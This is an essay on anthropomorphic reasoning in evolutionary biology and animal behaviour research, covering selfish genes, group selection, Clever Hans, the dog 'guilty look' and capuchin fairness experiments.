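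Where none of these grounds holds, a human-like model can suggest a hypothesis but gives no reason to believe it. A sailor may feel that a storm is following the ship and plot the storm's course as a result, which is worth doing. But storms do not descend from anything that hunts, no process has selected them for catching ships, and nobody modelled them on people, so the idea of pursuit gives no reason to expect the storm to follow the ship, even if it does.

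### Treating evolution as a choice

Evolutionary biologists often explain behaviour as if the animal had thought it through. In Okasha's examples, female rats kill malformed pups because they know the pups will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them, and honeybee workers eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. "Want" here stands for the advantage that made the behaviour spread. Biologists do not mean that the bee literally wants anything, since its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid for that.

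Confusing why a behaviour evolved with what triggers it can mislead an experimenter. Some plankton rise and sink in the water each day. They respond mainly to light, but the benefit probably comes from something linked to light, such as avoiding predators. If so, "they want to avoid predators" is a fair summary of why the behaviour evolved, but it is a poor guide to what would make the plankton move in a laboratory tank.

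In 1998 the philosopher Elliott Sober gave this habit an exact form and called it the heuristic of personification. According to the heuristic, if natural selection controls which of several traits evolves in a population, the trait that evolves is the one a rational agent would choose from among them if it wanted to maximise its fitness. For now, fitness means the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect.

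The heuristic works when selection and the imagined agent rank traits by the same quantity and both end up with the highest-ranked one. Thicker fur keeps a mammal warm but takes food to grow and may slow the animal down. A biologist can weigh these effects as if choosing a coat, then check whether real animals have fur of about the best thickness. Selection can only keep variants that mutation has supplied, so the biologist has to leave out coats that are easy to imagine but that no mammal could grow.

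### Where the agent chooses the wrong trait

Sober was interested in where deliberation and evolution come apart, and the prisoner's dilemma is one such place. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 unit of fitness and gives the partner 3, and that they play only once. A player then gets the following:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
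|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting leaves a player 1 unit better off whatever the partner does. A rational agent who takes the partner's act as fixed will therefore defect, so the heuristic predicts that defection will evolve.

But suppose that individuals tend to meet their own type, as happens when relatives live near each other. With an assortment of 0.5, an individual meets its own type half the time and a random member of the population the other half. If one individual in ten cooperates, cooperators have a cooperating partner in 55 per cent of their games, and defectors have one in only 5 per cent. Cooperators then average 0.65 units and defectors 0.15. The gap equals the assortment times the benefit, minus the cost (0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5). It doesn't depend on how common cooperation is, so cooperation spreads until no defectors are left.

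The agent reasoned correctly about a single game. But selection depends on how well cooperators do on average compared with defectors, and cooperators have better partners. An agent who thought "individuals like me mostly meet individuals like me" would have cooperated, but decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence of someone else's.

The heuristic can also fail because of the way parents pass on genes. Animals carry two copies of most genes, and the copies may be different versions, or alleles. Suppose that individuals with one copy each of alleles A and B are fitter than those with two copies of either. The agent would choose to have one of each. But when two such individuals mate, on average half their offspring get two copies of the same allele, so the fittest combination can never spread to the whole population.

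If B has frequency q, a copy of B has another B as its partner with probability q, so its average fitness is 1 − qt. A copy of A has another A as its partner with probability 1 − q, so its average fitness is 1 − (1 − q)s. Selection stops changing the frequencies when these averages are equal, at q = s/(s + t).

The usual example is the sickle-cell allele. One copy protects against malaria, but two copies cause a severe disease. Suppose, with made-up round figures, that people with no copies are 10 per cent less fit than people with one (s = 0.1), and people with two copies are 90 per cent less fit (t = 0.9). The allele then settles at a frequency of 0.1. At that frequency, only 18 per cent of people have one copy, the genotype the agent would have chosen, while about 81 per cent lack the protection and 1 per cent have the disease.

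### Changing what the agent wants

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton found a way to repair the first failure. His measure, inclusive fitness, counts an individual's offspring, excluding those it owes to help from others. It then adds the effect of the individual's behaviour on how many offspring others have, weighted by how closely the individual is related to them. The weight is 0.5 for a full sibling.

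An agent that wants to maximise inclusive fitness can still treat the partner's act as fixed. Cooperating costs it 1 and gives the partner 3. If their relatedness is 0.5, the partner's benefit counts as 1.5, so the agent cooperates. Hamilton's rule states the general condition, which is that relatedness times benefit must exceed cost.

This does not help with the sickle-cell case, where the agent's goal was not the problem. Hamilton's rule is also this simple only when costs and benefits are additive. Suppose two cooperators get in each other's way, so that each gets 1.2 units instead of 2. With the same assortment of 0.5, cooperation spreads while it is rare but stops spreading once a quarter of the population cooperates. Whether the agent should cooperate now depends on how many others do. One can keep the rule by letting the costs and benefits change with the make-up of the population,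 but then the agent's calculation is no longer simple.

Population geneticists have tended to distrust this approach. In *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, Ågren and Patten (2022) trace some of this distrust to P. A. P. Moran's proof that a population's average fitness can fall even in a model without chance. They also quote the population geneticist Marc Feldman, who dismissed the idea that "animals sit there optimizing things".

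### An agent needs one purpose

Biologists can already say what each of an animal's traits is for. Okasha thinks that describing the animal as wanting something adds to this, because functions belong to traits whereas goals belong to the whole animal. Describing a fly as trying to leave offspring assumes that its traits all evolved because they contributed to that one end. Okasha calls this unity of purpose. A person whose goals and actions conflict badly enough is hard to describe as wanting anything in particular, and so is an organism whose traits evolved for conflicting ends.

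In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying a Y. These males make far fewer working sperm, which is bad for the fly but good for the X chromosome, because all the surviving sperm carry it. The fly's courtship matches that of an animal trying to reproduce, but its sperm production does not.

A parasite can have a similar effect. Ants infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp themselves to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat them. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. During the day, the same ants forage normally.

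In Okasha's third case, which is hypothetical, a gene makes a mother mouse kill any pup that lacks a copy of it. The gene could spread even though the mother would leave fewer surviving young. Biologists could explain the killing, but not as something the mouse was trying to achieve.

These cases are exceptions because organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their parts. For example, when cells divide to make eggs and sperm, both copies of a gene normally have an equal chance of being passed on. Because such conflict is suppressed, treating an animal as a single agent usually works. According to a review of Okasha's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, organisms are therefore the primary examples of biological agents, more than genes or groups. Yet biologists have also had considerable success treating genes as agents, especially when an organism's parts are in conflict.

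### Asking what a gene wants

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins asked what a single selfish gene is trying to do. He allowed himself the question on condition that he could always translate it back into respectable terms. Saying that genes are "trying" to increase their numbers means that most existing genes are ones whose effects increased their numbers. Selection justifies the comparison, as it does for organisms. Genes can persist as copies after the bodies that carry them die.

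The biologist David Haig used this way of thinking to explain genomic imprinting. Mammals use both copies of most genes, but for some genes only the copy from a particular parent is active. This is puzzling because silencing the other copy removes the protection of having a spare.

Haig asked what each copy stands to gain. Suppose that extra food from the mother benefits a fetus by 1 and harms her later offspring by 3 in total. Each later offspring has a one-in-two chance of carrying the gene copy that the fetus got from its mother, so the expected loss to that copy is 1.5, which is more than the benefit. If only half of the later offspring have the same father as the fetus, each has a one-in-four chance of carrying the fetus's paternal copy. The expected loss to the paternal copy is then 0.75, which is less than the benefit. The paternal copy should therefore promote the fetus's growth more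 than the maternal copy does.

Haig and Mark Westoby published an early version of this theory in 1989. Two years later, geneticists reported that fetal mice use almost only the paternal copy of *Igf2*, which makes a growth factor. If that copy is defective, the pup grows to about 60 per cent of normal weight, while a defective maternal copy makes little difference. Mice instead use the maternal copy of *Igf2r*, which makes a receptor that removes this growth factor. Pups without a working maternal copy grow too large and usually die around birth.

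The theory also predicts that imprinting is less useful in egg-laying animals, because the mother has supplied most of the food before the father's genes can affect how much she gives. As predicted, chickens and platypuses use both copies of *Igf2*. Humans fit the theory less well, since most people use both copies of the receptor gene. Ågren and Patten judge that the evidence as a whole agrees well with the theory. Researchers have used population-genetic models to confirm that imprinting can evolve when the maternal and paternal copies differ in their relatedness to others, though some models make narrow assumptions, such as that every female mates with two males.

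In *Troubled sleep*, Haig remarks that people seem strongly disposed to see relations between parents and offspring as harmonious, and that evolutionary biologists often neglect the conflict. If so, picturing genes with rival interests was useful partly because it countered another human picture, that of the happy family. Gardner and Ubeda (2017) have since treated the gene as an agent to sort every known conflict within a genome into three types, according to whether the conflict concerns where the genes came from, where they are going or where they are now. Imprinting belongs to the first type.

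Asking what a gene wants can give the wrong answer when the details of inheritance matter. Females have two X chromosomes and males have one, so an X chromosome spends two-thirds of its time in females. One would expect it to "want" effects that help females, even if they somewhat harm males. But in Manus Patten's 2019 population-genetic model, alleles on the X chromosome spread more easily if they helped males.

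The reason is that almost every female with a rare allele has only one copy, and the ordinary copy beside it can dilute its effect. In a male, the allele has no partner and acts at full strength. If one copy has half the full effect in females, the weaker effect exactly cancels the extra time the X spends in them. If one copy has either more or less than half the full effect, males have the advantage in the model. Patten had assumed complete dosage compensation, which means that one X in a male has as much effect as two in a female. He and Steven Frank later showed that without this assumption, the bias can switch back towards females. Ågren and Patten adopt a distinction between a chromosome's agenda and its power. Imagining oneself as the chromosome is enough to find its agenda, but working out its power requires a genetic model.

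Hamilton's work also led to the idea that a gene could spread if it gave its carriers a visible sign, made them recognise the sign in others, and made them favour those who had it. Dawkins used a green beard as the sign, and biologists now call such genes green beards. He thought it unlikely that one gene would do all three things. Biernaskie, West and Gardner recount in *Are greenbeards intragenomic outlaws?* that green beards began as a thought experiment and that biologists later discovered some in real populations.

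Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross found a green-beard gene in fire ants in 1998. In colonies with several queens, workers with a particular version of the gene *Gp-9* kill queens that lack it once those queens begin to lay, apparently recognising them by smell. Dawkins had imagined carriers helping each other rather than harming non-carriers, but the effect on the gene's frequency is similar. He was partly right to doubt that a single gene would produce both the signal and the response to it. *Gp-9* lies in a block of several hundred genes that ants inherit as a unit, so different genes may produce the smell and the attack. The thought experiment showed that a green-beard gene could exist and what to look for, but not how common such genes would be.

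### Asking what a group wants

In a 1962 book, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards treated the group as the unit that has a purpose. *On the False Allure of Group Selection* (Tooby, 2023) summarises Wynne-Edwards's claim that selection among groups had widely produced adaptations that sacrifice an individual's reproduction to keep the group from outgrowing its food supply. A sensible person managing a fox population would likewise limit the number of cubs before the rabbits ran out.

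Foxes that hold back do not keep the benefit to themselves, because the rabbits they leave uneaten also feed the cubs of foxes that breed as fast as they can. By Hamilton's rule, if restraint lowers a fox's fitness by 1 unit and raises its neighbours' fitness by a total of 3, it spreads only if the neighbours' relatedness to that fox is more than one-third. Foxes that share a territory might be that closely related, but the foxes of a whole district would not be. In Okasha's terms, such a group lacks unity of purpose.

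Critics such as David Lack and George Williams also offered a rival explanation for apparent restraint. A bird that lays fewer eggs than it could may raise more chicks, because it can feed all of them. Its restraint can then be explained by its own reproduction, without any benefit to the group. By the end of the 1960s, most evolutionary biologists had sided with the critics. Tooby calls the wider shift to selection on genes the most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin.

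Michael Wade then tested what happens when selection among groups is strong. In an experiment published in 1976, he started populations of flour beetles with 16 adults each and counted the adults after 37 days. In one set of populations he founded each new round from the largest, and in another from the smallest. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds the lines selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. In control populations, where Wade did not choose among groups, numbers fell from over 200 to near 50. Selection within groups was evidently reducing numbers, and choosing the largest groups mostly prevented that decline.

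The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used this experiment in a widely read lesson about wishful thinking. In his retelling, when beetles were selected for small populations, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than to restrain their breeding.

Wade's results were more mixed. On average, adults in the lines selected for small groups ate fewer eggs and larvae than adults in the controls, but these lines differed widely. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, others took longer to develop, and others were less fertile. Wade concluded that there are many ways to keep a population small. Goldsby and colleagues, who also draw on later work, describe cannibalism as lower in the lines selected for large groups and higher in those selected for small ones.

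Cannibalism was therefore only part of the response. Wade's 1976 paper does not appear to include evidence that the beetles singled out female larvae. The low fertility in some lines even resembles the restraint that Yudkowsky says did not happen, though a beetle that lays fewer eggs is not necessarily holding back for the good of the group. His broader point still holds in a weaker form. Wade selected for small populations and got whatever traits produced them in each line, including some that a kindly planner would never have considered.

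The experiment shows that selection among groups can work when an experimenter applies it strongly, but not that it is strong in nature, so it does not prove Wynne-Edwards right either. Selection among groups can fail even in captivity. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* reports no response after six rounds of selection for larger or smaller populations, and suggests that this kind of selection may need very small populations, low migration or both.

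Goldsby and colleagues measured the effect of migration using self-copying computer programs that compete for space. They divided the programs into 400 groups. A program copied itself faster if it did a better-rewarded task, but the groups whose members did the widest variety of tasks were more likely to replace other groups. With competition only within groups, groups did an average of 0.77 tasks out of a possible five. Adding competition between groups raised this to 4.51. In some of these groups, the programs with the best-rewarded tasks evolved to limit their own reproduction, which let other lineages survive alongside them. But when 5 per cent of offspring moved to another group, the average fell to 2.99 tasks, and at 20 per cent it fell to 2.05.

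So selection can produce roughly the kind of restraint Wynne-Edwards expected, if groups compete hard and few outsiders join them. His mistake was to expect such restraint to be common without checking whether animals live in groups like these.

### Does this language corrupt biology?

Some biologists would like to stop using the language of wants altogether. In a 2006 review of a book on genetic conflict, Brian Charlesworth praised the book but complained that it was surprisingly anthropomorphic, since genes do not "want" anything and evolution is a mechanical process of changing frequencies. Ågren's *Looking at genes through a human lens* quotes a harsher criticism from the plant scientist David Hanke, who wrote that "biology is sick" because biologists attribute values to things that have none. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith allows that thinking in terms of agents can help, but calls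 it a trap because people who start thinking about little agents with agendas find it hard to stop.

Lucy Sullivan made perhaps the fiercest attack, on what she called the "Oxford school of biological science fiction". She was responding to a paper by Laurence Hurst and Hamilton on why there are separate sexes, but she mainly criticized another writer's commentary on it. When two sex cells fuse, each brings its own mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy, and the two sets may conflict. Hurst and Hamilton proposed that separate sexes evolved so that only one sex would pass on its mitochondria. Sullivan objected to phrases in the commentary such as "murderous mitochondrion" and preferred neutral words like "incompatibility".

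Hurst and Hamilton built a mathematical model of how a gene that destroyed its own cell's mitochondria could spread. They also compared organisms whose cells fuse during sex with organisms that only exchange nuclei, and found separate sexes only where cells fuse. Replacing "murderous" with a neutral word would have changed neither result.

Ågren and Patten defend this combination as "licensed anthropomorphizing", a term they take from the biologist Alan Grafen. A biologist first asks, "If I were a gene on this X chromosome, what would I do to get myself passed on?" The question is licensed because the biologist then builds a mathematical model to see whether the answer holds. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith worked in much the same way. He was happy to think "If I was a gene, I would do so-and-so", so long as he could afterwards write equations showing that the idea worked.

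This is a good answer to Charlesworth and Hanke, because the imagined agent is no longer the evidence. It would also have caught the mistakes about cooperation and the X chromosome. In a popular article, Ågren goes further and suggests that anthropomorphic thinking is most useful for things totally unlike people. That may be true of genes, since nobody is likely to think a gene has feelings. But the method works for genes because selection has shaped them, and it would not work for storms, which are also totally unlike people but have not been selected for anything.

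Godfrey-Smith's worry is harder to answer, because a model can only be used to check the ideas that somebody brings to it. Ågren and Patten admit that thinking about selfish genes can lead biologists to rely too much on conflict as an explanation. Mitochondria usually come from one parent, while the genes in the nucleus come from both, which is a well-supported explanation for why the two conflict. Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants, also usually come from one parent, so the same argument should apply to them, but conflicts between chloroplasts and the nucleus seem to be extremely rare.

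Human terms can also affect which questions biologists ask. In a survey for *Terminology in ecology and evolutionary biology disproportionately harms marginalized groups*, 17 per cent of participants named anthropomorphic terms as harmful. Many of these terms were about sex and relationships, such as "harem" and "promiscuity". The paper suggests that the prejudices behind such words may shape what scientists study, and notes that ornithologists have done less research on song in female birds than in males. This does not show that the words caused the neglect. But if they did contribute, even a careful mathematical model of male song would not have revealed the problem.

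## Testing the human reading of an animal against simpler ones

A human reading of an animal explains its behaviour by human-like thoughts or feelings. A biologist who imagines what a gene would do can use equations to check whether the strategy works, but nobody can write equations for a horse that seems to add or a dog that seems ashamed. Testing the human reading in these cases requires an experiment whose result could count against it.

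Many demonstrations could not provide evidence against the human reading of an animal. Suppose a horse taps out the answers to sums with its hoof. One might expect it to be right nine times in ten if it can do arithmetic, but also if it has learned to stop tapping when the person in front of it relaxes. A thousand correct answers in front of that person would give no reason to prefer either explanation. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. The researcher therefore has to name a rival explanation and find a situation in which the two predict different things.

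It also helps if whoever records the behaviour does not know which result to expect. Then someone has to repeat the experiment, preferably with other animals, because many studies of animal behaviour use only a few.

### A horse that answered sums

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, taught his horse Hans much as he would have taught a child. By 1904 Hans was famous for answering questions with taps of his hoof. Strangers sometimes got correct answers even when von Osten was away, which made deliberate trickery unlikely. A scientific commission passed the problem to the psychologist Oskar Pfungst.

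Pfungst's rival explanation was that Hans was picking up something from the questioner. If so, Hans should fail when the questioner did not know the answer, so most of the experiments had one condition in which the questioner knew it and one in which he did not (Skeptical Inquirer, 2013). In a test quoted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020), von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans to add them. Only Hans had heard both numbers, and he got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men immediately repeated each test knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31 right.

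To find out which sense Hans was using, Pfungst next fitted him with large blinders and had the questioner stand to one side, as he describes in *Clever Hans*. Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 tests where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89 per cent of the 56 tests where he could. In another 11 tests, he strained so hard to look round that nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and Pfungst counted these separately.

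An earlier series of 108 tests with smaller blinders shows why he needed a separate count of the doubtful cases. Hans was right 24 per cent of the time when he could not see the questioner, and 72 per cent of the time in the 39 doubtful cases. Von Osten counted the doubtful cases as ones in which the horse could not see. By his count, Hans was right a little over half the time without seeing the questioner, and a newspaper reported that the horse could answer in blinders.

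Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After setting a problem, the questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. To check the order of events, one observer timed the head with a stopwatch while another timed the hoof. The head nearly always moved first when Pfungst or another regular questioner, Schillings, worked with the horse. The results for von Osten were less clear because his movements were the smallest, and he declined to take part in a further series of tests.

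Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When asked to add 3 and 4, Hans tapped 14 if Pfungst didn't straighten up until then. Hans even started tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note. The whispered sums had shown that Hans was not adding, but Pfungst had to produce the answers at will to show that Hans was responding to the questioner's movements instead.

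The people who admired Hans believed he could do arithmetic and did not realize how well he could see. They could not see the questioner's movements themselves, so it did not occur to them that a horse might. Rivas and Burghardt describe this kind of mistake as anthropomorphism by omission. As far as Pfungst could tell, Hans never looked at the objects he was supposed to count or the words he was supposed to read. This was a clue that he was not working out the answers himself, because a child doing the same lessons would have had to look.

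### The dog's guilty look

Wynne suspected that dogs cringe because they have been scolded before, not out of remorse. This is hard to test at home, where the dogs that get scolded are mostly the ones that have misbehaved. Horowitz (2009), in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"*, separated scolding from misbehaviour in an experiment with 14 dogs. An owner forbade the dog to eat a treat and left the room. Either the dog then ate the treat or the experimenter took it away. When the owners came back, they scolded their dogs or greeted them warmly, depending on what Horowitz had told them, sometimes falsely, about the dog's behaviour.

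| What happened | If the look expresses guilt | If the look is a reaction to scolding |
|---|---|---|
| Dog ate the treat, owner scolded it | Look | Look |
| Dog ate the treat, owner was friendly | Look | No look |
| Dog did not eat the treat, owner scolded it | No look | Look |
| Dog did not eat the treat, owner was friendly | No look | No look |

Most of what owners see at home belongs in the top and bottom rows, where the two explanations agree. In the experiment, the dogs showed no more of the look when they had eaten the treat than when they had not, but they showed more of it when their owners scolded them. Scolding had the strongest effect on dogs that had done nothing wrong, possibly because dogs that had eaten the treat expected trouble and were less startled.

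Many owners object that their dog looks guilty before they have discovered anything, so the look can't be a reaction to scolding. Julie Hecht and her colleagues tested this in 2012 by asking owners to judge from their dog's greeting whether it had eaten forbidden food. Overall, the owners did better than chance, but they had seen what their dog did in an earlier trial and may have guessed that it would do the same again. When the researchers looked only at the owners most likely to be judging from the greeting, they found that those owners' guesses were unreliable.

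Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced by the dogs' action*, removed that difficulty by randomly choosing which dogs got to eat the food. They tested 96 dogs in Croatia. For half of the dogs, the experimenter made sure food was lying there when the owner came back, so there was no sign of a misdeed. The owners watched their dogs for ten seconds without speaking to or touching them, then said whether they thought the dog had eaten the food. Of the 48 owners whose dogs had eaten it, 26 said yes, as did 26 of the 48 whose dogs had not. Whether food was visible made no difference either, with 26 owners saying yes in each case.

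This last result also counts against Wynne's explanation, at least in its simplest form. If a dog cringes at the sight of damage because it has been scolded after such damage before, missing food should have had some effect. A missing piece of ham may be a weaker signal than a broken vase, but an explanation that doesn't credit the dog with human feelings still needs testing.

Ostojić and colleagues point out a weakness in the experiment. The experimenter stayed in the room and, if a dog hesitated, touched the food or tapped the floor beside it. Some dogs may have taken this as permission, in which case they had nothing to feel guilty about. Using a machine instead of an experimenter would be better. All of these experiments are about what the look means. A dog could in principle feel something like guilt without showing it in a way its owner would recognise, and nobody has yet found a good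 test for that.

### Cucumbers and grapes

The claim that monkeys object to unfair rewards has been tested much more, and it is harder to settle. In Brosnan and de Waal's *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), female brown capuchins worked in pairs, handing tokens to an experimenter in return for food. Capuchins will eat cucumber but greatly prefer grapes. Duncan's *Yerkes study* (2003) reports that the monkeys completed 95 per cent of exchanges when both got cucumber. The rate fell to 60 per cent when the partner got a grape for the same work, and to 20 per cent when the partner got a grape for less work. Some monkeys threw the cucumber at the experimenter, and the video became one of the best-known in the study of animal behaviour.

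In a fourth condition, the subject had no partner, and the experimenter put a grape where the other monkey usually sat. Subjects completed only 55 per cent of exchanges. Wynne objected in 2004 that monkeys refused about as often in this condition as in the unequal one. By his figures, they refused 43 per cent of the time when a partner got the grape and 49 per cent when nobody did. With no partner present, the monkeys could not have been reacting to another monkey's better treatment. Perhaps seeing a grape simply makes cucumber disappointing.

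Brosnan and de Waal replied that the averages hid a difference. Over a session, refusals became more common when a partner was getting the grapes and less common when the grapes were only on view. Disappointment alone does not obviously predict that, so the reply has some force. But they found the difference in a reanalysis, and their original, more cautious test had not found it to be significant.

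The anthropologist Joseph Henrich also objected that a capuchin that refuses cucumber makes the inequality worse, because it gets nothing while its partner goes on eating grapes. In the ultimatum game, which economists use to study fairness, one person proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A person who refuses a low offer therefore removes the inequality. Brosnan and de Waal answered that the monkeys had no way to change the division. Both researchers had wanted to know only whether a monkey would react to it at all, as a possible forerunner of the human response.

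Fletcher (2008), in *Attending to the Outcome of Others*, ran a test in which the disappointment explanation should not apply. Seven male capuchins chose between two drawers. Both gave the chooser one piece of the same food, but one gave a partner one piece and the other gave the partner three. The monkeys chose the equal drawer more often than chance would predict when a partner was present, but chose at random when there was no partner, although the same three pieces were in view. Six of the seven chose the equal drawer more often with a partner present, but only one monkey's individual results were significant. The design does not rule out that the monkeys just dislike seeing a neighbour eat well, which would lead them to choose the same drawer whatever their own share. Testing that would require varying what the chooser gets.

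Dozens of such experiments, most with small groups, have given conflicting answers. In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) collected the raw data from 23 studies in which an animal could accept or refuse a reward. The data covered 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species, including five monkeys from the original 2003 study. The table gives the results for all species together. The odds of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of acceptances, so a figure of 1 means no difference.

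| Comparison | Odds of refusal multiplied by | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partner does better than the subject, against all other trials | 1.3 | 0.97 to 1.7 |
| Better food in view, against no better food in view | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Better food in view and a partner does better, against better food merely in view | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.4 |

The bottom row separates the two explanations. If animals object to unfairness, it should matter that a partner is doing better, whereas if they are disappointed, only the sight of the better food should matter. The data appear to show the second pattern. People show an extra effect of comparison with others in equivalent experiments, so the method can detect one. Ritov and colleagues planned only the top-row comparison in advance, so the other two are somewhat weaker evidence.

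The evidence is much less certain for capuchins alone. With 43 monkeys, the estimated effect of a better-treated partner was about 1.5, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.7, which is compatible with no effect or with quite a large one. The effect of disappointment was not significant either. The analysis left out experiments in which animals choose between two divisions, so it does not overturn Fletcher's result, though that result came from only seven monkeys.

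Defenders of the original finding say the response depends on details such as how hungry the animals are and whether they sit side by side. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, a 2025 paper on capuchins, likewise describes inequity results as varying with apparently minor features of the experiment or housing. Ritov and colleagues reply that hunger and the gap in food quality ought to affect disappointment too, and they did find evidence of disappointment. A sense of fairness that appears only in some laboratories would also be an odd basis for cooperation in the wild.

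The animal may be disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given it a grape and didn't, rather than in the food. This "social disappointment" explanation competes with the fairness explanation, though it is hardly less human. Researchers test it by having a machine hand out the food, since an animal should expect nothing from a machine. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, used both people and machines. Their bonobos refused more often when a partner was doing better. Social disappointment could not explain this, although the results with machines only partly fitted an aversion to inequity. These findings do not conflict with those of Ritov and colleagues, who had data on only five bonobos. The fairness explanation has lost most of its support as a general account of cooperative animals, but it may still be right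 about bonobos.

### Observers who know what to expect

It is fairly easy to see whether a monkey has handed over a token, but harder to see whether an ant has made a threat, so the observer's expectations can affect the result. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar (2013) measured this effect in *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*. Researchers test whether ants recognise members of their own colony by putting ants together and recording any aggression. Some signs of aggression are subtle, such as a brief opening of the jaws. Researchers expect nestmates to get along, so they can easily overlook these signs in ants they believe are nestmates.

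Of 79 studies of how ants treat nestmates and strangers, only 29 per cent kept the observer from knowing which ants came from the same colony. Observers saw aggression between nestmates in 73 per cent of these blind studies, but in only 21 per cent of the others. The measured difference between how ants treated nestmates and strangers was also about twice as large when the observers knew. Researchers who work blind may be more careful in other ways too, so perhaps the observers' expectations don't explain the whole gap.

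Frank Tuyttens and his colleagues avoided this problem in 2014 by having students score the same video footage twice, with different information each time. The students recorded more panting in cattle when they believed the weather had been 5°C warmer, and judged hens' behaviour more favourably when they believed the hens came from an organic farm.

Neither result depends on comparing an animal with a person, but such a comparison can supply the expectation. Many researchers have two people score the same behaviour and check that they agree. This helps catch careless mistakes, but not bias that arises because both scorers know the dog has just eaten the sausage. Similarly, the agreement among Heider and Simmel's viewers did not show that the triangle was angry.

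### Morgan's canon and its critics

In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule that one should not explain an animal's action by a higher psychological process if a lower one will do. His terrier, Tony, had learned to open a garden gate gradually, by trial and error. Morgan knew this because he had watched the earlier attempts, but a visitor who had not seen them might have thought that the dog understood the latch. The modern form of the rule is to prefer the simplest psychological process that predicts the behaviour.

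Morgan's canon is good advice if it means always considering a simpler explanation, and it would have helped von Osten. But many researchers also use it to choose the simpler explanation when two fit the evidence equally well. Pfungst did not need this rule, because he had an experiment. Where there is no such experiment yet, researchers who follow the rule are assuming that animals usually have the simpler process, and one can ask what justifies that assumption.

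For apes, Frans de Waal would start from the opposite assumption. Humans and chimpanzees share a recent ancestor, so if they behave alike in similar circumstances, one inherited process would require fewer evolutionary changes than two that evolved separately. An explanation with a simpler mechanism may therefore need a more complicated evolutionary history. De Waal called the habit of ignoring this anthropodenial. His argument is a reasonable guide to what to test, but it makes a poor default too. In Ritov and colleagues' data, 81 chimpanzees gave no sign of caring whether a partner did better, although people plainly do care.

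In *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, Andrews and Huss find a similar bias in how researchers use statistics. An experimenter starts with a null hypothesis, usually that the animals lack the ability in question, and rejects it only when the data would be surprising if it were true. Psychology students learn that wrongly rejecting a null hypothesis (a Type I error) is worse than failing to reject a false one (a Type II error). This makes sense as long as researchers who fail to reject the hypothesis conclude only that they don't know. But some conclude that the animals lack the ability. This is a positive claim, and making it falsely is as much a mistake as falsely claiming that the animals have the ability. Andrews and Huss call this mistake a Type IIA error and the bias behind it anthropectomy, from the Greek for cutting out the human.

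They also doubt that there is any neutral way to choose the null hypothesis. One textbook advises picking the boring outcome, but people disagree about which outcome is boring. Some would be amazed if chimpanzees could tell what others are thinking, and others would be amazed if such close relatives of humans could not.

Starting with "no difference" is practical because it makes an exact prediction, whereas "capuchins have some sense of fairness" does not predict how often they should refuse. But this does not justify concluding that there is no difference, and the capuchin results show how easy that mistake is to make. The title of the 2024 analysis, "No evidence for inequity aversion", is accurate. In the discussion, Ritov and colleagues ask whether animals have any of the basic elements of human fairness, and write that the results "suggest that they do not". That is a fair reading for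 all the species together, but it claims too much for capuchins, whose odds of refusal might be more than twice as high when a partner does better.

Dacey, in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, thinks that intuitive mistakes about animals are more varied than giving them too much or too little intelligence, which is where both Morgan and his critics tend to assume the danger lies. A 1961 photograph shows Ham, a chimpanzee, shortly before his flight into space. He seems to be grinning with excitement, but in chimpanzees this expression is a fear grin, and Ham had good reason to be afraid. Happiness takes no more intelligence than fear, so looking for a simpler process, as Morgan's canon recommends, won't correct the mistake. Even people who know about the fear grin still see a happy chimpanzee.

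People also misjudge animals for reasons unrelated to faces. They more readily attribute minds to animals that move at about human speed, so they may underestimate slow ones. Someone who watches an animal succeed at a task can forget the hundreds of practice trials that came before. In a task with a 50 per cent chance of success, the successes feel more meaningful than the failures. No single upward or downward adjustment to people's judgments of animals would correct all these mistakes.

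Dacey also doubts that telling people to avoid a bias does much good. In one experiment, people glimpsed a black or a white face and then had to say quickly whether a picture showed a tool or a weapon. Those asked to ignore race made more stereotyped errors than those given no such instruction. In another, people planned to think a particular word whenever they saw a black face. This reduced the bias when the word was "safe" but not when it was "accurate". Dacey concludes that people need specific contrary information at the right moment, and suggests that researchers work from a checklist of rival hypotheses and known errors.

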